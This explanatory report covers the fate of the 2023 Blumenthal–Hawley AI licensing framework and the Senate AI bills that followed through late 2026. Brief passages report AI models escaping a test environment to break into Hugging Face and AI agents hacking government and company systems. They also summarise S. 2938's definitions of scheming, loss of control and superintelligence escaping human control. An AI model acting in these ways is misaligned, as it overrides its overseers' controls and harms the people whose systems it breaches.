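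Less demanding AI bills also stalled. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee approved several, including the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. Neither was enacted before the Congress ended, although both had bipartisan sponsors and finished text, and would have required far less of AI companies than licensing.

### How opponents could stop a bill

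The clearest evidence about Senate procedure comes from other bills that Blumenthal and Hawley supported. Cruz's objection alone stopped the Section 230 bill. The Rules Committee approved two of Klobuchar's bills on AI in elections. One, written with Hawley, would have banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates, and the other, written with the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski, would have required labels on political ads. Klobuchar said in September 2024 that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was "having an issue with them," and she feared they would not reach the floor before the November election. Neither bill became law.

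These bills were much narrower than the framework, and by Klobuchar's count, at least 18 states had already acted on election deepfakes. A bill to license OpenAI would have given opponents many more reasons to object.

One senator's objection, however, only prevents a bill from passing by unanimous consent. A bill with 60 supporters can still pass if the majority leader spends several days of floor time on it. Hawley understood this, so he asked both parties' leaders for votes in April. A few opponents could therefore block mainly those bills that the leaders did not think were worth the time. The framework never reached that stage, because there was no bill for Schumer to schedule.

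Companies had good reasons to oppose a licensing law, and some said so. Kang (2023) predicted in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework* that the technology industry would resist the framework, and named IBM and Google. Chamber of Progress and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, were among the signers of the December 2023 letter against the Section 230 bill, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

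Lobbying grew quickly between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, and Meta's total rose from about $19 million to about $24 million. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, found that the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 458 to 648.

These figures show how much attention the companies gave Washington, but little about their lobbying on the framework. Companies must report which subjects they lobbied on and their total spending, but not how much they spent on each subject or which side they took. Meta was also lobbying on children's safety, privacy and competition. OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly endorsed licensing, but a company can support an idea in a hearing and later work against the details.

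Harris, who had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes, told the subcommittee that industry lobbyists there would ask legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may," turning a requirement into a suggestion. He suspected that the lobbyists were out of touch with their own chief executives, who kept asking for regulation. Blumenthal was less charitable, saying that companies say "we're in favor of regulation, just not that regulation." Harris's firsthand account is plausible, but it concerns California's legislature, and in Congress the sponsors never published a text that lobbyists could weaken.

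### Republicans and the change of control

In July 2023, Klobuchar warned that without quick action "we could decay into not just partisanship but inaction," as Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) reported. By that September, senators at a Rules Committee hearing disagreed mostly along party lines about how far the government should regulate deceptive AI content in politics, according to FedScoop's *Senate lawmakers see a need to legislate against deepfakes threatening elections*. They agreed only that some action was needed in a narrow set of dangerous cases. In December, Cruz complained that many Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI with "a very heavy hand."

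Opposition hardened during the 2024 campaign. Donald Trump promised to cancel Biden's order, won the election in November, and revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had also taken control of the Senate by then.

The Republican takeover of the Senate cannot explain why there was no bill in 2023 or 2024, because the two senators missed their first deadline more than a year before it happened. Hawley was also a Republican, and he introduced a bill with Blumenthal under the new majority. But Republicans had controlled the House since January 2023, so even a bill with strong support among Senate Democrats would have needed House Republican leaders to schedule a vote. That was a serious obstacle from the day the framework came out, and two other technology bills show how much it mattered.

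### Two bills that went further

The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal also co-wrote, had most of the advantages that the framework lacked. He and Marsha Blackburn first introduced it in February 2022. It would have required social media companies to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation.

Unlike the framework, the Kids Online Safety Act had legislative text, so critics could object to particular provisions and the sponsors could change them. Some gay and transgender rights groups feared that state attorneys general would use the bill's duty of care to suppress material they disliked. In February 2024 the sponsors removed the states' power to enforce that duty, several groups dropped their opposition, and the bill soon had more than 60 sponsors. Schumer brought it to the floor in July. The Senate voted 86–1 to end debate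 and passed the bill 91–3, as part of a package with a children's privacy bill.

A House committee approved a different version of the bill in September, but Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, had concerns about free speech and never brought it to a vote. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

At the September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal cited the 91–3 vote as a reason to think AI proposals could win the same support. The vote was better evidence that a broad technology bill could pass the Senate if its sponsors spent two and a half years revising it and the majority leader gave it floor time, and that even then the House could ignore it. It also showed that a few determined opponents could not stop a bill with that much support, so Senate procedure explains less of the framework's failure than Cruz's objection suggests.

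The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar introduced in June 2024, was much narrower. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule, so Congress did not have to create an agency. The bill also did not give victims a new right to sue.

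Even this bill took two attempts to pass. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, but it failed to get through the House when congressional leaders dropped it from a large spending bill. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again in February. The House followed in April by a vote of 409–2, and Trump signed it on May 19.

One proposal in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, a ban on sexual deepfakes of real people, did become law through a bill by other senators. The bill's main author was Cruz, who had blocked the Section 230 bill. He did not object to all rules for technology companies, and this bill was the kind of narrow measure he had told Hawley he preferred.

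Both bills had bipartisan support, but so did the framework, so that support was clearly not enough. The framework's breadth seems to have been the difference. A member of Congress who voted for the TAKE IT DOWN Act had to agree only that people should not publish such images and that platforms should take them down. Voting for a bill based on the framework would have meant accepting a new agency, licenses, private lawsuits, export controls and rules on children's use of AI, and a member who disliked any one of these had a reason to vote no.

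Two cases cannot prove that breadth was decisive. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also had the support of First Lady Melania Trump and of a president whose party controlled both chambers. Sexual deepfakes had identifiable victims, some of whom campaigned for the bill, while the worst harms that licensing was meant to prevent had not happened.

### Which causes have the best evidence

Blumenthal did not tell the September 2024 hearing what was holding up the text, so explaining why there was no bill requires some inference. The obstacles to passing one are easier to document because they stopped other bills. The table ranks the causes from best supported to least.

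| Cause | What it helps explain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Senate procedure and control of floor time** | No law | Strong: it stopped narrower AI bills from the same senators, though it did not stop the Kids Online Safety Act |
| **Unsettled terms for granting or refusing a license** | No bill | Fairly strong: the subcommittee was still looking for a standard after a year, and the 2025 bill postponed the permanent rules |
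| **The Commerce Committee and Schumer's separate process** | No law | Fairly strong: Commerce received the Section 230 bill, and Schumer preferred separate bills to one large law |
| **Republican opposition and the change of control** | No law | Moderate for 2023 and 2024, when the House was the main barrier; stronger from 2025 |
| **The sponsors' greater agreement on lawsuits** | No bill | Moderate: Hawley kept returning to the right to sue, but he never withdrew his support for licensing |
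| **Company lobbying** | Possibly both | Weak: spending rose, but the disclosures do not connect it to the framework |
| **Biden's executive order** | No bill | Weak: it covered some of the same ground, but both sponsors kept calling for legislation |

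## What have Blumenthal, Hawley and other senators proposed since?

The next senators to propose licensing were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine, none of whom led the subcommittee. They published a plan to license frontier models on April 16, 2024. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed their own bills in 2025, but none would create a license. The main one would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing program and would leave permanent rules for Congress to write later.

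### The Romney group's license

*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator King's office, called the Romney group's plan the first in Congress to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI. The plan covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It gave other senators much less to disagree with than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which covered deepfakes, personal data and children's use of AI as well as licensing.

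The group also set a compute threshold, which the 2023 framework lacked. Its plan applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, well above GPT-4's total, if they were general-purpose or meant for a sensitive field such as bioengineering or cybersecurity.

*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, proposes oversight of hardware, development and deployment. Companies that sold or rented very large amounts of computing power would have to vet their customers and report the biggest purchases. Developers would notify the government before a large training run and protect the model from theft. They would need a license before releasing it, with terms that depended on the risk. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, while a more dangerous one might be licensed only for vetted customers.

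These tiers gave the regulator more choices than approving or refusing a model, and they dealt with open-weight models, which Blumenthal and Hawley had not mentioned. But the group did not say what test would separate a low-risk model from a dangerous one, so it did not solve the problem holding up the earlier framework.

The four senators also did not choose a regulator. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* notes that they proposed several candidates, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the list of risks was too short. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that a system its developers could not control might cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people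 were using it.

The group settled on the Commerce Department when it introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) on December 19. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office there, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce*. The office would have tested frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* adds that the bill would have set standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming and prohibited the deployment of risky models.

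An office that can test a model and stop its release functions as a licensing agency. The bill therefore came closer to what Altman had described in May 2023 than anything Blumenthal and Hawley have introduced. But the Congress had only 15 days left, and Romney retired when it ended.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their main bill, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. Hawley's office presented it in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. FedScoop contrasted the bill with President Trump's move away from the Biden administration's safety policies.

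The bill gives the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, whereas the 2023 framework would have needed a new agency. The department was a practical choice because it already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have supercomputers, secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use counts as its developer, so a startup that made major changes to someone else's very large open model would be covered. The duties begin when a company takes steps toward a training run.

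The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature. Each change to the threshold would therefore face the same obstacles as a new law.

Every covered developer would have to take part in the program and give the secretary whatever was needed to run it, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. That is much more than developers now have to give any American regulator. It would also put copies of the leading companies' most valuable property in one department, and the bill has no specific rules for protecting them.

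Under S. 2938, a developer that did not comply could not deploy its system, and publishing an open model counts as deployment. The fine for refusing to take part, or for deploying anyway, would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

The department's testers would try to get around a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expected real attackers to use. They would look for "adverse AI incidents," such as a threat to critical infrastructure, use of the system as a weapon by a foreign adversary, or "scheming," in which an AI system deceives the people running it. These incidents also include loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to cover any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," even a chatbot that answers in French after being told to use English. The breadth matters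 less because the definition determines what the department studies and does not make a company liable for such an incident.

Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, the secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight and then update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Whether the bill creates a license

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and gives the Energy Department everything it asks for. The testers find that the model gives useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. They would send the company a formal report on the risk and could recommend ways to contain it. The company could still release the model, because it had met its duty to take part.

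The bill is therefore not a licensing law, since the government could keep a model off the market if its developer would not cooperate, but not because the model was dangerous. Nextgov/FCW described the bill as blocking deployment until a model met safety criteria, but the text contains no such criteria. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to submit their models for government testing before release. That may be what the senators intended, but the bill only requires the program to "offer" testing and developers to "participate." It does not require the tests to be finished before release.

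Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that the bill gave the department no power to regulate AI developers but would still be "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalty for withholding information. This argument has some merit, since the secretary could hold up a release by repeatedly asking for more material. The bill sets no deadline for the department and no procedure for appealing a request. But the blog's claim that the program would certainly turn into active regulation goes too far, because the secretary could only make recommendations, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry them out.

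Those recommendations must still cover licensing. The secretary's plan must "recommend evidence-based standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures." It must also suggest any changes to the government that permanent oversight would need, such as a new agency. This wording implies that the plan will include some licensing requirements, but a secretary who opposed them could propose very weak ones, and the secretary serves a president who has rejected mandatory rules.

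Testing first makes sense because the framework had stopped over what a model should have to show. The subcommittee's witnesses could not agree on this in 2024, and a few years of government tests might give Congress a better answer. However, the department could discover a serious danger and have no authority to act on it. It might also lack the staff to discover one, since the bill provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News.

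Another gap in the deployment ban is that it applies only when a developer gives someone outside the company access to a model. A model can do damage before then. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Under S. 2938, the department could have demanded information about those models during their development, but the ban would not have stopped the test. Roll Call reported that at Hawley's hearing in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, recommended requiring evaluations during development and internal use.

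### Separate bills for data, lawsuits and children

The senators introduced other parts of the framework separately. In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that used their personal data or copyrighted work to train AI without their express consent. The framework promised consumers control over their data but did not mention copyright. The bill would also cover material that companies scrape from the web.

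Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on the same day as S. 2938. The act would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Judge Conway had already treated a chatbot as a product in the Character.AI case, but her ruling did not bind other courts.

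The AI LEAD Act fills in several details that the framework left open, including the grounds for suing a developer. PolicyRisk lists four: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. The last is a form of strict liability. Claimants would still have to prove that the product caused their injury, which may be difficult when a chatbot is one of several influences on a person in distress.

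The bill would also limit a developer's strict liability when the business deploying its system had made a major change without permission. In the earlier example of a bank whose AI exposed loan applicants' records, the developer's liability could depend on whether the bank had made such a change. If the user was under 18, companies could not easily argue that a danger was too obvious to need a warning.

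The bill would give people four years to sue and would also let state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill would also apply to harms that happened before it became law. The article describes this as a fairness and due process concern, since companies could owe damages under rules that did not exist when they released their products.

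*Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors' summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that companies often rushed products to market without designing them for safety, and cited the deaths of several teenagers who had used chatbots. The senators said in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Hawley's office, that the bill would give companies a reason to design safer systems. Hawley had made the same argument for lawsuits in May 2023.

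The GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced in October 2025 with Blumenthal as a cosponsor, has made the most progress. According to Senator Britt's office, it would ban AI companions for minors and require these chatbots to disclose that they are not human (*U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The 2023 framework asked for "strict limits" on children's use of generative AI but did not specify any. That year, Hawley also pressed Microsoft to raise its chatbot's minimum age to 18. The GUARD Act would make that age limit law, but only for AI companions.

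The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for an amended version of the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026 (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). Cruz, who had blocked the Section 230 bill, voted yes. Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* shows that a House member introduced a companion bill the same day. It also helped that the GUARD Act and the AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley, Blumenthal and Durbin all sit, while S. 2938 went to Commerce.

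wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act* shows the bill reaching the Senate calendar in May. Blumenthal's older Kids Online Safety Act was in a similar position after a Senate committee approved it unanimously in August. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, reported that the House had passed its own version, so the two chambers would have to settle their differences.

### Power bills and hacking agents

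In February 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the GRID Act, which addresses data centers' power use, a subject missing from their framework. The bill would require data centers to have their own source of power, so that they don't raise other customers' electricity bills, and to disclose how much power they use, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). After Republicans lost both chambers in November, Hawley called for a moratorium on data centers and urged Republican senators to act while they still had a majority.

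A data center moratorium could slow AI development more than any license the framework described, because companies need data centers to train and run their models. But it would apply whether or not a model was dangerous.

Hawley's other new bill, introduced with Chris Murphy, responded to AI agents that had broken into government websites and companies' systems. Graham reported that it would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness, and much harder to prove than a strict liability claim under the AI LEAD Act.

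The criminal part of the bill addresses a problem Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, described at the September hearing. Hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for people. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while doing something else, prosecutors might not find anyone who intended it. Ohm also thought state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers could support some cases, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

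Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938 at the same hearing. The two senators were still working together, but Hawley emphasized lawsuits and Blumenthal emphasized testing, much as they had in 2023.

### What remains of the framework

| Bill | Part of the 2023 framework it takes up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Preserving American Dominance in AI Act** (Romney and others) | Licensing, in the form of a power to stop risky models | Lapsed in January 2025 |
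| **AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act** (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Control over personal data; the right to sue | Not enacted |
| **AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938** (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Testing and federal oversight, but no license | Sent to the Commerce Committee; not enacted |
| **AI LEAD Act, S. 2937** (Durbin, Hawley) | Liability in court | Sent to the Judiciary Committee; not enacted |
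| **GUARD Act, S. 3062** (Hawley, Blumenthal and others) | Limits for children; telling users they are dealing with AI | Approved by committee 22–0; not enacted |
| **GRID Act** (Hawley, Blumenthal) | None | Not enacted |
| **Hawley–Murphy bill on AI agents** | Liability, but only for hacking | Not enacted |

Any of these bills still pending on January 3, 2027, will lapse. In June 2026, the U.S. Senate record for S. 2938 listed no action after its referral to the Commerce Committee, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* listed none for that bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee. King, a member of the Romney group, and Welch had signed on to the AI LEAD Act in March.

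Senators have put most of what the framework promised consumers and victims into separate bills, but they have scaled back its plans for a regulator. S. 2938 has no independent oversight body, no rules to protect its staff from industry capture and no public database of incidents. It also drops the framework's second category of licenses, for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, because a face-matching system needs far less computing than the bill's threshold.

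The senators have not explained why they dropped the idea of requiring a license immediately. One likely reason is that there was no agreed safety standard. Another is that Trump and most Republican leaders opposed new rules, so a testing program had a better chance than a licensing agency.

The 2025 bill, S. 2938, is more drastic than the framework in one respect. It covers artificial superintelligence, which the framework never mentioned, and defines it roughly as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, works independently for long periods and might change itself to escape human control. If such a system seemed likely to arise, the Energy Department would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization."

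### The fight over state laws

By 2025 Congress was also arguing about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In May, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz wrote a Senate version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Hawley opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed to a five-year compromise with Cruz, then withdrew her support and proposed an amendment to remove the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

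The result overstates senators' support for state regulation, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed and he was certain to lose. The vote did show that Congress would not easily override state laws without replacing them.

Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over those laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration still had to win in court or persuade Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. The June order on voluntary testing ruled out mandatory licensing.

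Supporters of federal rules could thus then offer preemption in return for Republican votes and industry support. Neither of the main 2025 bills contains that trade. S. 2938 does not mention state law, and the AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

### The Senate talks of autumn 2026

The most serious attempt at such a trade came from Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, who was now majority leader. Their draft would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, Stan reported. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In exchange, the law would override state AI laws. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable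 precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

This would have been stronger than S. 2938 in the most important respect, because an official could have stopped a dangerous model even if its developer had cooperated. It was still weaker than a license, because a company could release its model unless the government objected. Cruz, who had blocked the Section 230 bill in 2023 partly out of concern for American AI companies, was now negotiating a government power to keep their products off the market.

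The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. In a September 16 letter to the Senate's leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies objected to the other part of the proposed deal, asking that federal law be a minimum that states could exceed. They also asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

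*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 16 that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially passed. Solender reported that Speaker Johnson had indicated the House would do nothing on AI before its recess, and that Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The talks stalled before the end of the month. By then, the only bill Congress could plausibly have passed before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

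The White House offered a voluntary alternative on September 29, when AI executives signed a commitment to use "layers of controls and audits." Trump called it "morally binding," but no court could enforce it. At Hawley's hearing the next day, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the country could not rely on such promises. Most of the Republicans there stayed closer to Trump's position and stressed competition with China.

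Other senators kept writing narrower or partisan plans. One bill would have required certain AI companies to disclose more and put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of enforcement (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

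### After the election

The Democratic victory in November made AI an issue in the party's leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, promised to advance bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for harm (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wants a joint committee to oversee the industry. Schumer named protection from rising energy costs among his priorities.

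Van Hollen was replying to John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, who had asked both candidates for a plan they could start on their first day. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), Hickenlooper suggested outside evaluation, clear rules for holding companies accountable and a select committee on AI. He also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. This would prohibit a kind of research outright, which the 2023 framework did not propose.

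The idea of a separate regulator has also returned. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power over AI companies, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

Trump has softened his tone but not accepted rules of this kind. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported. A testing program like the one in S. 2938 might fit his remark about guardrails, but a license that an official could refuse would be hard to reconcile with his opposition to robust regulation.

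Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Democrats toward lighter rules. The expected Senate count supports this prediction. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and, if every senator voted, 11 to override a veto, along with two-thirds of the House. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead add AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, which would give Trump more to lose from a veto.
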